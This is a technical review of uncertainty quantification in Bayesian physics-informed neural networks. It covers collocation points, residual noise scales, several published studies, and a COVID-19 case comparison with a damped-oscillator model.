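The cubic fitted to the eleven sine measurements had an sd of 4.0 at $x=3$, because the data and the flat prior allowed it to bend steeply up or down. Knowing that the measurements came from a frictionless spring rules out most of those curves. The displacement $u$ of such a spring satisfies $u''+ku=0$, where $k$ is the stiffness divided by the mass. If $k=1$, every solution has the form $A\sin x+B\cos x$, and the measurements determine $A$ and $B$ well. The sd at $x=3$ falls to 0.037, less than the 0.049 at the edge of the data, and the interval is centred on the true value.

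Most differential equations have no explicit solution like this one. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) instead approximates the solution by learning to match the data and satisfy the equation.

### From a loss to a posterior

Call the network's output $u(x;w)$. Its residual is the amount by which it violates the equation, which for the spring is

$$r(z;w,k)=u''(z;w)+k\,u(z;w).$$

Software can calculate the derivatives exactly from the network's formula, so the residual is available at any input $z$, with or without a measurement there. The inputs at which the user asks for a small residual are called collocation points. With $N$ measurements and $M$ collocation points, training minimises

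$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(u(x_i;w)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}r(z_j;w,k)^2,$$

where the user chooses the weight $\lambda$. Grosso and colleagues note that a PINN can in principle extrapolate where a purely data-driven model generally cannot, but that users should always validate the extrapolation and attach uncertainty estimates.

A Bayesian PINN, or B-PINN, replaces the loss with a posterior. The first term becomes the usual likelihood of the measurements, with noise sd $\sigma$. The second becomes another normal likelihood, as if someone had measured the residual at each collocation point and found zero, with an error of sd $\sigma_r$. The weights have a prior, and so does $k$ if its value is unknown. Multiplying everything together gives the joint posterior

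$$p(w,k\mid D)\propto p(w)\,p(k)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal N\big(y_i;\,u(x_i;w),\sigma^2\big)\prod_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal N\big(0;\,r(z_j;w,k),\sigma_r^2\big).$$

In *Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for real-world nonlinear dynamical systems*, Linka, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) write the posterior in this form for an oscillator with unknown damping, stiffness and offset. The interval comes from posterior draws, as in any BNN, but each draw also includes a value of $k$.

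Comparing the two formulas shows that every choice of $\lambda$ implies a residual sd:

$$\sigma_r=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M}{\lambda N}}.$$

With eleven measurements, 20 collocation points, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the implied $\sigma_r$ is 0.13. Leaving $\lambda$ at 1 therefore makes an assumption about how accurately the spring obeys its equation, though few people who do so would think of it that way.

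The user can treat boundary and initial conditions as extra measurements or build them into the network. *Improved Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Flores, Graf and colleagues, 2025) uses the form $u_0+(1-e^{-(t-t_0)})\,g(t;w)$, where $g$ is the network. Every draw then equals $u_0$ at time $t_0$, so the credible interval has zero width there.

The prior on $k$ can matter more than the prior on the weights. The spring's measurements cover less than a third of a cycle and contain so little information about $k$ that, on their own, they would leave it with an sd of about 1. If the user knows only that $k$ is $1\pm0.1$, the prediction's sd at $x=3$ rises from 0.037 to 0.16, even though the form of the equation is exactly right.

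### Where the collocation points stop

A collocation point outside the training range constrains the function there. Without such points, a B-PINN behaves like an ordinary BNN outside that range, except that it extrapolates from a better fit within the range.

Suppose the spring obeys its equation exactly up to $x=1$. From 1 to 3, the residual takes a separate constant value on each of 20 stretches of length 0.1, with a prior sd of 10. This leaves the function about as free at $x=3$ as the cubic did. A residual of size $\rho$ on a stretch centred at $s$ moves the function at $x=3$ by about $0.1\,\rho\sin(3-s)$, so the variances are easy to add.

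| Collocation points beyond $x=1$ | Residual sd $\sigma_r$ | sd at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.45 |
| One per stretch, as far as $x=2$ | 1 | 1.68 |
| One per stretch, as far as $x=3$ | 1 | 0.35 |
| Two per stretch | 1 | 0.25 |
| One per stretch | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 100 per stretch | 1 | 0.05 |
| One per stretch | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Every row has the same eleven measurements and the same prediction at $x=3$. Extending the collocation points from the edge of the data to $x=3$ makes the credible interval ten times narrower.

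In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) measured how much accuracy PINNs lose when their collocation points end before the test period. They trained ordinary PINNs on three standard equations with 8,000 collocation points, none later than $t=0.5$, and tested them between $t=0.8$ and $t=1$. Then they retrained only the output layer on 80 more collocation points between $t=0.5$ and $t=0.8$, chosen where the residual was large. The table gives the error relative to the size of the solution, averaged over ten runs.

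| Equation | Points up to 0.5 | 80 points added |
|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Burgers | 0.09 | 0.08 |

These gains are modest, but none of the added points fell in the test period. Also changing the activation function reduced the errors to 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. The first column makes the original networks look slightly better than they were, because Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues used the true solution between 0.5 and 0.8 to decide when to stop training. They did not compute intervals.

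Collocation points need computing time but no measurements, so someone who trusts the equation up to $t=1$ has no reason to stop placing points beyond $t=0.5$. Even then, *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a small residual at finitely many points need not determine a unique solution. For example, $u=0$ also solves the spring's equation, and only the measurements or the initial conditions rule it out.

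### Three settings that act as one

The table has two pairs of rows with equal sds, and they follow from the residual's part of the log posterior. If the user multiplies the whole equation by a constant $c$, that part is

$$-\frac{c^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M}r(z_j)^2.$$

Doubling the number of collocation points in the same region roughly doubles the sum, and dividing $\sigma_r$ by $\sqrt2$ doubles the factor in front of it. Either change gives the equation about twice the weight without any new observation. In a PINN loss that averages over collocation points, the equation's weight doesn't grow with the number of points, but in a product of likelihoods it does.

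The constant $c$ affects the interval even though it doesn't change the physical law. The equations $10u''+10u=0$ and $u''+u=0$ describe the same spring, but with $\sigma_r$ kept at 1, the first gives an sd of 0.05 at $x=3$ and the second gives 0.35. A change of units can have a much larger effect. A second derivative per square millisecond is numerically a millionth of its value per square second, so a user who converts the equation from seconds to milliseconds without converting $\sigma_r$ has practically removed the law from the model. Linka and colleagues found in 2022 that rescaling the equation alone changed both the fit and the width of the interval.

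### Whether the interval is a belief about nature

A posterior represents belief only if the prior and likelihood behind it do. This is straightforward for the measurements, because $\sigma$ describes an instrument's noise and one can check it by repeating a reading. At the collocation points, the equation's residual is assumed to be zero rather than measured, so there is no reading to repeat and no such check on its noise scale.

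If the user is certain of the law, $\sigma_r$ should be zero. Extra collocation points then add no knowledge about the spring and only help the computer find functions that satisfy the equation everywhere. A small positive $\sigma_r$ is here a numerical tolerance, and a reasonable test of it is whether the credible interval stops changing as $\sigma_r$ shrinks further.

If the user thinks the law is only approximately right, $\sigma_r$ should describe how far it may fail. But the product of independent terms treats a failure at $x=2.00$ as unrelated to one at $x=2.01$, while real failures, such as a little friction that the equation leaves out, persist from one point to the next. A user who believes that the residual on each stretch has an sd of 1 should get an sd of 0.35 at $x=3$, whatever the number of collocation points. With 100 points per stretch, the independent version gives 0.05 because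 it averages the 100 errors as if they were independent.

The interval can represent a belief about nature only if someone can justify $\sigma_r$, the number of collocation points and the units together as a description of how the law might fail. In practice, users tend to choose these settings because training went well with them. The interval then reflects the training set-up, and a colleague with the same data and physics could publish one seven times as wide.

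### The original B-PINN experiments

*B-PINNs* (Yang, Meng and Karniadakis, 2020), which introduced the method, largely avoids this difficulty. It considers equations of the form "differential operator applied to $u$ equals $f$", where $f$ is a source such as a heat supply, and assumes that sensors measure $f$ with known noise. The second likelihood therefore compares the network with these measurements rather than with invented zeros. Doubling the number of sensors does add new information, and the noise sd describes the sensors' measurement error.

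Yang and colleagues used networks with two layers of 50 tanh units and standard normal priors on all 2,701 weights and biases. They found that the prior for $u$ at a given input was close to normal, but the priors for its first and second derivatives were not. The equation acts on those derivatives, so a user who checks only whether the prior gives plausible values of $u$ misses part of the prior that matters.

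HMC, MFVI and dropout were compared on simulated problems with noise standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1. The first equation was $0.01\,u''=f$ on the interval from $-0.7$ to 0.7, with 16 sensors for $f$ and one for $u$ at each end. With HMC, the errors mostly stayed within two standard deviations, and the intervals widened with the noise. MFVI failed completely to recover $u$. On a nonlinear version with 32 sensors, MFVI's mean was good, but its standard deviation was large at the boundaries, even though there were sensors there. On a two-dimensional Allen–Cahn equation with 500 sensors for $f$, the errors of MFVI and dropout exceeded 50% in parts of the domain and often lay outside two standard deviations. Dropout's intervals barely changed with the noise level.

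In two further problems, the equation contained an unknown constant $k$, whose true value was 0.7 in the one-dimensional problem and 1 in the two-dimensional one. The results below are each method's error in $k$ divided by its reported standard deviation.

| Method | $k=0.7$, noise 0.01 | $k=0.7$, noise 0.1 | $k=1$, noise 0.01 | $k=1$, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
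| MFVI | 2.0 | 2.1 | 37 | 3.4 |
| Dropout, 1% | 3.2 | 7.1 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Dropout, 5% | 1.5 | 10 | 55 | 41 |

HMC is the only method here whose standard deviations one could use, though four estimates are too few to establish coverage. Yang and colleagues took the dropout figures from the values of $k$ over the last 10,000 training steps, so they are not posterior standard deviations. In the one-dimensional problem, an ordinary PINN overfitted the noisier data and estimated $k$ as 0.591, compared with 0.665 for HMC.

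They also replaced the network with a sum of 20 fixed functions with random coefficients. This model's estimates of the same constant were 0.706 and 0.694, with standard deviations similar to the network's. At least in one dimension, the good results came from the equation and the sampler and did not depend on thousands of weights.

None of the equation problems tested extrapolation, because the sensors covered the whole domain. The only predictions beyond the data were in a regression without an equation. The two-layer network was given 32 measurements of $\sin^3(6x)$, with $x$ between $-0.8$ and $-0.2$ or between 0.2 and 0.8, and predicted from $-1$ to 1. HMC's intervals widened in the gap and at both ends, much like those of a GP with the same prior. MFVI's were too wide in the gap and too narrow at the ends. Yang and colleagues described their work as addressing uncertainty from noisy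 data, and listed uncertainty about the type of equation as a separate source.

### Learning the noise in a transformer

Most later B-PINNs use collocation points, where they treat the equation's residual as if it had been measured as zero. Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, applied B-PINNs to a transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. They modeled the temperature of the transformer's oil, which determines how fast the insulation ages. They used the one-dimensional heat diffusion equation and readings taken every minute for four days. The network output a temperature and a noise variance that could change with position and time. All the Bayesian versions used variational inference.

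Ramirez and colleagues scored the predictions by root mean square error and by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower when a predictive distribution is both narrow and close to the observed value.

| Method | Root mean square error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| B-PINN, learned noise | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| B-PINN, fixed noise | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Dropout PINN, learned noise | 1.90 | 0.97 |
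| Ordinary PINN | 2.55 | – |

The B-PINN and dropout both predicted a maximum insulation ageing of just under nine minutes, but the largest standard deviation was 1.5 minutes for the B-PINN and 13 minutes for dropout, which makes the dropout estimate useless for planning maintenance.

The benefit of learning the noise is less certain. Ramirez and colleagues also measured the miscalibration area, the area between the curve of actual coverage against stated probability and the diagonal where the two are equal. It is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. The B-PINN scored 0.196 with learned noise (standard deviation 0.162 across repeated runs) and 0.214 with fixed noise (standard deviation 0.059). Neither value is good, and the difference is too small relative to the variation between runs to show that either version is better calibrated.

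Nearly all the width came from the learned noise, which ranged from about 0.10 to 1.4, while the epistemic part ranged from 0.001 to 0.016. When Ramirez and colleagues added artificial noise to the inputs, the learned noise grew and the epistemic part stayed about the same, as it should. They found that the epistemic part was larger where the errors were larger, but it was too small for this to show in the total. As with the cubic, noise learned inside the training range may be wrong outside it. The study doesn't test this, because the network received boundary temperatures from the same four days that it predicted.

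It does show that the number of collocation points matters, with CRPS best at 10,000 points and worse at 5,000 or 20,000. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that too few points leave the epistemic uncertainty too large, and that too many suppress it and inflate the learned noise. They set the weight on the residual's log-likelihood by hand, to $10^{-4}$. For a fixed residual sd, this is the same as making the sd 100 times larger. A different weight would probably have changed the best number of points, so 10,000 isn't a reliable default.

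### A small residual is not a small error

The collocation points control the residual, but an engineer cares about the error in $u$. Flores and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with the simplest possible equation, $du/dt=f(t)$ with a known starting value. If $R(t)$ is the network's residual, its error at time $\tau$ is

$$\hat u(\tau)-u(\tau)=\int_{t_0}^{\tau}R(t)\,dt.$$

A network can satisfy the equation at a given time and still be wrong there, because earlier errors can persist. For example, if the residual is 1 for the first half second and zero afterward, the error is 0.5 at every later time. In a cosmological example, Flores and colleagues found nearly the largest and nearly the smallest error at points with the same residual.

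For some equations, including first-order linear ones, one can calculate a guaranteed bound on the error from the residual. This takes only the equation and the network, not measurements, so it also works outside the training data, provided the equation still holds there. Flores and colleagues first trained an ordinary PINN on the equation alone. They then trained a BNN to reproduce the PINN's output, using the error bound at each input as the standard deviation of the noise. For comparison, they also trained BNNs in one step with a residual likelihood.

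They tested this on four models of the expansion of the universe. The table gives the miscalibration area outside the training region. Bounds were available for only two of the models.

| Equation | Sampler | Residual likelihood | Two steps | Two steps with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cosmology | HMC | 0.444 | 0.424 | 0.168 |
| Standard cosmology | MFVI | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.155 |
| Varying dark energy | HMC | 0.152 | 0.072 | 0.194 |
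| Varying dark energy | MFVI | 0.357 | 0.495 | 0.216 |
| Quintessence | HMC | 0.021 | 0.096 | – |
| Quintessence | MFVI | 0.349 | 0.377 | – |
| Modified gravity | HMC | 0.430 | 0.487 | – |
| Modified gravity | MFVI | 0.427 | 0.452 | – |

The bounds helped a great deal for the standard model. For varying dark energy, they improved MFVI compared with the residual likelihood but made HMC worse. Without bounds, the two-step method did worse than the residual likelihood in five of the eight rows and tied in one. Inside the training region, it had lower miscalibration than the residual likelihood in seven of eight cases, so choosing between the methods based on those results would have been misleading for the region outside.

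Flores and colleagues attribute the dark-energy result to applying the PINN's error bounds to a different network, the HMC network trained to imitate it. Outside the training region, the PINN stayed close to the truth, with a median relative error of 3%, so its error bounds were narrow. The HMC network drifted to a median error of 65%, but its intervals still used those narrow bounds. Centring the interval on the PINN itself would have avoided this, since a valid bound guarantees that the true solution of the equation lies within the interval.

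### Can physics justify overconfidence?

Landgren and Taylor (2025), in *Predictions with limited data*, argue that the apparent overconfidence of a B-PINN can be desirable. Few functions satisfy a strong physical law, so the posterior should be narrow.

Their main example was the equation for an entangling surface, which physicists use to calculate quantum entanglement in a curved spacetime. The solution has two branches. Each had training data near the boundary and a small amount near the point where the branches meet, and the network had to fill in the gap between them. They used variational inference and tuned the settings for both accuracy and coverage, but coverage was still below the stated probability at every level on one branch and at almost every level on the other.

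Two simpler equations gave the same result. For $u''+e^u=0$ with $u=0$ at both ends, most of the errors were negative and too large for the stated standard deviations. For the Van der Pol equation, a model of oscillating circuits, the network had collocation points over a whole cycle but conditions only at the start. Its predictions became less accurate further from the start, and its uncertainty rose, but not by enough. The equation and the two starting conditions determine the exact solution over the whole cycle, so the errors arose because the network solved the equation poorly, which its interval did not allow for.

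To tell justified confidence from the other kind, Landgren and Taylor define an information density $I(x)$, which measures how strongly the equation and conditions react to a small change in $u$, and a coupling

$$\mathrm{PCC}=\frac{\int I(x)\,dx}{\int \sigma^2(x)\,dx},$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the epistemic variance. They read a high value as a sign that physics has narrowed the posterior. But if a poor approximation halves every sd for no good reason, the PCC quadruples. Multiplying the equation by 10 raises the equation's contribution to $I(x)$ a hundredfold. Landgren and Taylor present the measure as a first diagnostic and not as a precise ranking, which is fair, but it cannot do the one thing the argument requires of it. Nothing in it depends on whether the prediction is right.

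Their argument is correct about the width of the intervals but probably not about their coverage. Knowledge of the law fully justifies the spring's sd of 0.037 at $x=3$, which is a hundredth of the cubic's. But a correct law should shrink the errors along with the sds and leave coverage unchanged. Landgren and Taylor's intervals missed too often even though their equations were exactly right. The likelier causes are the variational approximation and the settings of the fit. Landgren and Taylor multiplied the term that keeps the weights near the prior by $10^{-6}$, which is equivalent to assuming a noise sd of 0.007 if the loss averages squared errors over 100 points.

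Some of these errors were tiny, and an interval that narrowly misses the true value does little harm to someone who only wants the solution. But that is a reason to trust the prediction and ignore the interval, so it is a weak defence of a method meant to supply intervals.

An interval can be computed perfectly and still be misleading if the equation or its conditions are wrong. Suppose the spring's $k$ is really 1.21 but the user has fixed it at 1. The fitted curve passes within about 0.01 (a tenth of the noise sd) of the true function at all eleven measurements, so the data don't reveal the mistake. At $x=3$, however, the prediction is 0.14 and the truth is $-0.14$, an error of 7.6 posterior sds. A prior of $1\pm0.1$ on $k$ would have widened the interval enough to reduce the error to 1.8 posterior sds. That prior allows for a wrong constant, but not for friction or any other term missing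 from the equation.

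## Comparing the networks with a three-parameter physical model on COVID-19 data

When a physical law has a known solution, as the spring's equation does, one can put that solution into the likelihood and infer only its few parameters, without a network. In this report, "classical Bayesian inference" refers to this approach. In 2022, Linka and colleagues compared it with a BNN and a B-PINN on worldwide counts of new COVID-19 cases. They chose real data because most tests of B-PINNs use simulated data, for which the equation holds exactly.

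### One year of cases and three models

The data are the numbers of new cases reported each day in 2021, from the Johns Hopkins University database. The daily count fell to 281,223 on 16 February, rose to 905,378 on 29 April, fell to 296,808 on 22 June and rose to 819,336 on 10 August. The models were trained on the first 225 days, up to 13 August, and predicted the other 140. The training data end at the top of a wave, where the curve is flat.

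The physical model is a damped oscillator,

$$x''+c\,x'+k\,(x-x_0)=0,$$

where $c$ is the damping, $k$ the stiffness (with the mass set to 1) and $x_0$ the offset, the level around which the cases oscillate. Cases are in millions a day and time is in years. Linka and colleagues offer the equation as a simple description of the waves, not as a law of infection. If the year starts at a peak, the solution is

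$$x(t)=x_0+A_0\,e^{-ct/2}\cos(\omega t),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{k-c^2/4}.$$

The paper misprints the frequency as $k-c^2/2$, and so does the journal version. With the paper's estimates, the misprinted formula would give 64 waves a year instead of three. The reported period of 0.313 years agrees with the correct formula, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

The network has two layers of 32 tanh units and 1,153 weights and biases, each with an $\mathcal N(0,2^2)$ prior. The B-PINN adds $c$, $k$ and $x_0$ as unknowns and penalises the equation's residual at collocation points on every day of the year, including the whole period it predicts. HMC sampled both networks, and a self-tuning version of HMC sampled the three-parameter model.

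| | Classical inference | BNN | B-PINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | $c$, $k$, $x_0$, noise sd | 1,153 weights and biases | 1,153 weights and biases, $c$, $k$, $x_0$ |
| Noise sd | learned | fixed at 0.05 | value not printed |
| Fit to 225 days | decent | good | good |
| Prediction of 140 days | good | poor | disputed within the paper |
| Interval outside | follows the waves | wide | narrower than the BNN's |

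### Fit, prediction and width

The BNN fitted the training data closely but predicted poorly beyond it. An ordinary network of the same size continued the mid-August plateau as a flat line to the end of the year. The BNN's prediction was no better, but its interval widened within days, so users could at least see that the prediction was uncertain. Its prior did not favour waves, and the upper limit calculated earlier for the prior standard deviation, with 32 tanh units and these priors, is 11.5 million cases a day.

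The three-parameter model fitted the training data less closely than the networks did, because one damped wave cannot match every irregularity, but it stayed near the seven-day average through most of the predicted period. This is the same tradeoff as between the line and the cubic, except that the oscillator's constraints suit a series with regular waves, while the line's had nothing to do with the sine.

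That makes the comparison between the BNN and the oscillator rather one-sided, since it mainly tests whether it helps to know that cases come in waves of roughly equal length. The B-PINN had the same equation as the classical model, so comparing those two gives a better idea of what the network adds.

Linka and colleagues contradict themselves on how well the B-PINN predicts outside the training window. In the caption to their side-by-side comparison, they write that it fails to do so. In the text they credit it with reasonable predictive potential, and in a summary table they call that potential moderate. They also write that B-PINNs "perform best", although they earlier found this one less robust than classical inference. All of these statements remain in the published version, which gives no error figure for the 140 days that would show which is right.

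### Physics weight and training length

The plain PINN has no posterior, but it shows how strongly the prediction depends on the weight $\varepsilon$ given to the equation. Its loss was $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the mean squared error on the data plus $\varepsilon$ times the mean squared residual of the equation. With $\varepsilon=0$, the network predicted the flat line. As $\varepsilon$ rose from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, the fit inside the training window got worse and the prediction outside it got better. With $\varepsilon=1$, the data no longer affected the loss, and the network predicted a constant, which satisfies the equation exactly.

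Linka and colleagues recommended a weight of about $10^{-3}$ because it roughly minimised the sum of four losses, one of which was the prediction error on the 140 held-out days. The plain PINN's good prediction is therefore partly a result of tuning on the test data. A second version of the PINN, which learned its own weight during training, gives better evidence that the equation helps. It arrived at $0.007\pm0.003$, several times the recommended value, and also predicted well.

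Hindsight affected the other models too. The people who chose the oscillator had seen all three of the year's waves, but the training period contains only about two. The prior for the offset has a median of 0.56, which is also the average daily count for the whole year. This prior is broad (95% range 0.21 to 1.49), so it probably made little difference to the classical result. Still, the study fits a year whose data were already known and does not test a forecast made in August 2021.

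Linka and colleagues refitted the three-parameter model with 150, 175, 200, 225, 250 and 275 days of training data. All six predictions agreed reasonably well with the series. As the training period grew, the error outside it fell and the credible interval narrowed, but the error inside it rose. The 150-day fit matched the April peak best, and the 275-day fit matched the August peak best.

If the oscillator model were right, more data should lead to one set of constants that fits both peaks. Instead, each new stretch of data moved the estimated constants away from the values that fit the previous stretch, while their posterior narrowed. The paper nonetheless concludes that a narrower credible interval means a better fit. This doesn't follow, as the straight line showed, and here the interval narrowed while the fit to the training data got worse.

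When the training data increased from 150 to 300 days, the B-PINN's prediction error fell only slightly, while the plain PINN's error started high and fell a great deal. These errors come from different test periods, however. Each test runs from the end of training to the end of the year, so it covers 215 days after 150 days of training and 65 days after 300.

### Two posteriors for the stiffness

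The largest disagreement between the methods concerns the stiffness, which sets the timing of the waves.

| | Classical inference | Plain PINN | B-PINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping $c$ | $1.111\pm0.126$ | 1.251 | $1.312\pm0.391$ |
| Stiffness $k$ | $402.4\pm1.7$ | 374.6 | $319.4\pm38.6$ |
| Offset $x_0$ | $0.541\pm0.002$ | 0.558 | $0.571\pm0.020$ |
| Period, in days | $114.4\pm0.2$ | 118.6 | $128.4\pm7.8$ |

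The classical and B-PINN posterior means for $k$ differ by 83, which is 49 standard deviations of the classical posterior but only 2.2 of the B-PINN's. The classical posterior therefore effectively rules out the B-PINN's value, whereas the classical value is only somewhat unlikely under the B-PINN's posterior. The plain PINN's estimate is 16 classical standard deviations below the classical mean.

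To see what this means for a prediction, convert the sd of $k$ into an sd for the frequency. Since $\omega=\sqrt{k-c^2/4}$ and the damping hardly matters,

$$\mathrm{sd}(\omega)\approx\frac{\mathrm{sd}(k)}{2\omega}.$$

This gives $1.7/(2\times20.05)=0.04$ radians a year for the classical model and $38.6/(2\times17.86)=1.1$ for the B-PINN. If the phase is fixed at the start of the year, the phase errors at the end of the year are 0.04 and 1.1 radians. The timing of the December wave therefore has an sd of 0.8 days under the classical posterior and 22 days under the B-PINN's. A wave lasts about four months, so an error of 22 days can place a predicted peak where the wave is actually in steep decline.

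The classical figure is hard to believe because the two peaks in the training data are 103 days apart and the two troughs are 126 days apart. The peaks alone would imply a stiffness of 496, and the troughs alone 331. Weekly reporting patterns can move a daily maximum by a few days, which is too little to explain the 23-day difference. The posterior gives the period to within a quarter of a day, which can be right only if the waves repeat exactly and the irregularities are independent noise.

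The treatment of the data makes the sd smaller still. The paper uses one symbol for the seven-day average and for the data in the likelihood, so the posteriors probably come from the averages. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven days, but the likelihood treats them as independent. If the daily errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by seven without adding any information, so each parameter's sd is too small by a factor of about $\sqrt7=2.6$. Correcting for this would raise the sd of $k$ from 1.7 to about 4.5, and the B-PINN's mean would still be 18 sds away. The real correction should be larger, because a wave that departs from the oscillator does so for weeks at a time, which makes the daily errors correlated.

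### What could make one posterior 23 times wider

The B-PINN's standard deviation for $k$ is 23 times that of the classical method, although both methods used the same equation and the same 225 days of data. The averaging does not explain the difference, since it would narrow both posteriors alike.

Part of the explanation is that the models differ more than they appear to. The printed solution starts the year at a peak, and the amplitude $A_0$ is not among the inferred parameters. The B-PINN imposes only the differential equation, so the starting level and slope are free. Over about two waves, freeing the phase roughly doubles the standard deviation of the frequency. It also changes how errors build up, because the data then determine the phase most precisely in the middle of the training period. The B-PINN's timing error at the end of the year would therefore be closer to 15 days than 22.

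The noise models also differ. The classical fit learned its noise standard deviation, while the BNN's was fixed at 0.05, or 50,000 cases a day. If the B-PINN's was also 0.05, noise could explain the rest of the ratio only if the classical fit had learned a standard deviation below 5,000 cases a day, but the oscillator's errors are far larger than that.

That leaves the equation's error scale and the quality of the sampling. Linka and colleagues use the same symbol, $\sigma$, for the sd of the measurements and the sd of the residual, although the two have different units, and they do not give a value for either in the B-PINN. With a measurement sd of 0.05, the plain PINN's recommended weight of $10^{-3}$ corresponds to a residual sd of about 2. That sd applies to a stiffness term that reaches about 110, so the equation holds to within about 2%. If the B-PINN instead used 0.05 for both sds,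 its physics weight would be equivalent to $\varepsilon=0.62$, far above the range in which the plain PINN worked well.

### Dividing the equation by $k$

The last experiment in the paper bears directly on the sampling. Linka and colleagues divided the equation by the stiffness, so that the residual became

$$\frac{x''}{k}+\frac{c\,x'}{k}+(x-x_0),$$

and ran the B-PINN again. The predicted curve came closer to the data and the credible intervals became much narrower. They recommend this scaling as a way to improve the method.

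The direction of the change is odd. At a fixed residual sd, dividing the equation by 350 reduces its weight in the log posterior by a factor of more than 100,000. This should have widened the interval, as it did in the spring example, and made the prediction worse, as a very small weight did in the plain PINN.

Poor sampling in the first run would explain this. If the residual has a very small sd compared with its typical size, the posterior is a thin curved ridge in more than a thousand dimensions. HMC then has to take tiny steps, and the draws may still be drifting towards the ridge when the user starts collecting them. An interval computed from such draws reflects where the chain was at the time. Dividing by $k$ brings the terms to a similar size and broadens the ridge, so the second run may be closer to its own posterior. The plain PINN also improved after the rescaling, which suggests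 that the original equation was hard for any algorithm to handle.

But the experiment doesn't prove it, because $k$ is itself an unknown, so dividing by it changes the model as well as the scale. Take a fixed curve, write $u$ for its height above the offset, and ignore the damping. The original form favours the first of these values for $k$, and the divided form the second:

$$k_1=-\frac{\sum u''u}{\sum u^2},\qquad k_2=-\frac{\sum (u'')^2}{\sum u''u}.$$

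The second is never smaller than the first, and they are equal only if the curve obeys the equation exactly. Rescaling therefore pushes the stiffness upwards, possibly towards the classical value, which could improve the prediction even with perfect sampling. The paper gives no parameter values for the rescaled network, which would have helped to separate the two effects. It also reports no comparison between chains for either version. Comparing the December predictions of several chains with different starting weights would show whether the original width of $\pm38.6$ is a property of the posterior.

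### Did the intervals cover the Omicron rise?

The Omicron variant drove case numbers to record levels in the last days of 2021, which were part of the prediction period. Linka and colleagues do not discuss this rise or report the coverage of their credible intervals. They give 905,378 as the year's maximum, but the Daily Maverick (2021) reported more than 1.44 million cases on a single day in late December.

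The published estimates allow a rough check on the classical model. A damped oscillator's peaks get lower over time, so a curve fitted to the spring and summer cannot produce a higher peak in winter. The April record was a weekly average of 817,000 new cases a day, according to AFP's *World tops one million new daily Covid cases* (Medical Xpress, 2021). Even if the curve passed through that record, with the posterior means for $c$, $k$ and $x_0$ it would peak at about 740,000 on 10 December and then decline.

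Four counts of the last weeks can be compared, though their methods differ slightly. One is from WHO's *Weekly epidemiological update on COVID-19* (2021), one is from Reuters data in Cyprus Mail's *Tsunami of global Covid cases raises testing and quarantine fears* (2021), and two are AFP tallies, the later of which is in Medical Xpress' *Pandemic spirals, but deaths drop* (2021).

| Week | Counted, millions a day | Oscillator, millions a day |
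|---|---|---|
| 20–26 December (WHO) | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 22–28 December (Reuters) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 23–29 December (AFP) | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| Reported on 31 December (AFP) | 1.18 | 0.65 |

The oscillator predicted cases remarkably well up to Christmas, given that it had no training data after August. In the last week it missed by about half a million cases a day. Ignoring correlations between the parameters, the posterior sds in the paper imply an epistemic sd of only about 10,000 cases a day for that week, so the interval for the underlying curve missed the count by more than 50 sds. An interval for new observations would have needed a total sd of 270,000 to reach the count. That is about the height of the April wave above the offset, far larger than any noise estimate from the training data would have been.

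The B-PINN's interval was wider, but a wider spread of timings does not help much because the equation still requires the waves to shrink. The BNN had no such restriction, so its interval may have included the rise, but the paper does not report the widths needed to check.

The failure could have gone unnoticed in the average coverage over the whole period, since seven missed days are only 5% of 140. The Omicron rise came from a new variant, so even a careful analysis of the first 225 days could not have predicted it. To allow for such departures, a model needs an explicit term for its possible errors.

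### Later comparisons with known answers

The COVID-19 series has no true stiffness to compare with the posteriors. In *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Pilar, Heinonen and Wahlström (2025) used simulated measurements of a damped oscillator, with a gap between times 7 and 15. They obtained their reference posterior by sampling the oscillator's constants and initial conditions directly, which removes the mismatch in the number of free constants.

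They compared this reference with a B-PINN fitted by MFVI, a plain ensemble of 25 PINNs, and a repulsive ensemble of the same size. The last two columns below give the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

| Method | Error in curve | Error in constants | Distance, curve | Distance, constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PINN with MFVI | 0.131 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
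| Plain ensemble | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

The B-PINN's posterior for the constants was far too narrow and centred on the wrong values, whereas the posterior in the COVID-19 study was wide. Pilar and colleagues suggest that MFVI cannot represent correlations between the constants and the network weights, so it can roughly satisfy the equation only by holding the constants almost fixed. Many of the B-PINN's draws still violated the equation, with successive peaks of the wrong height. The posterior's width also depended on the weight of the prior term, which the user sets by hand. The way a B-PINN's interval is computed can thus make it much wider or much narrower than the classical interval for the same law.

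The plain ensemble was the most accurate, but its predictions almost collapsed to a single curve, leaving hardly any usable interval. The repulsive ensemble came closest to the reference, but this result is for a gap in simple simulated data and does not include interval coverage.

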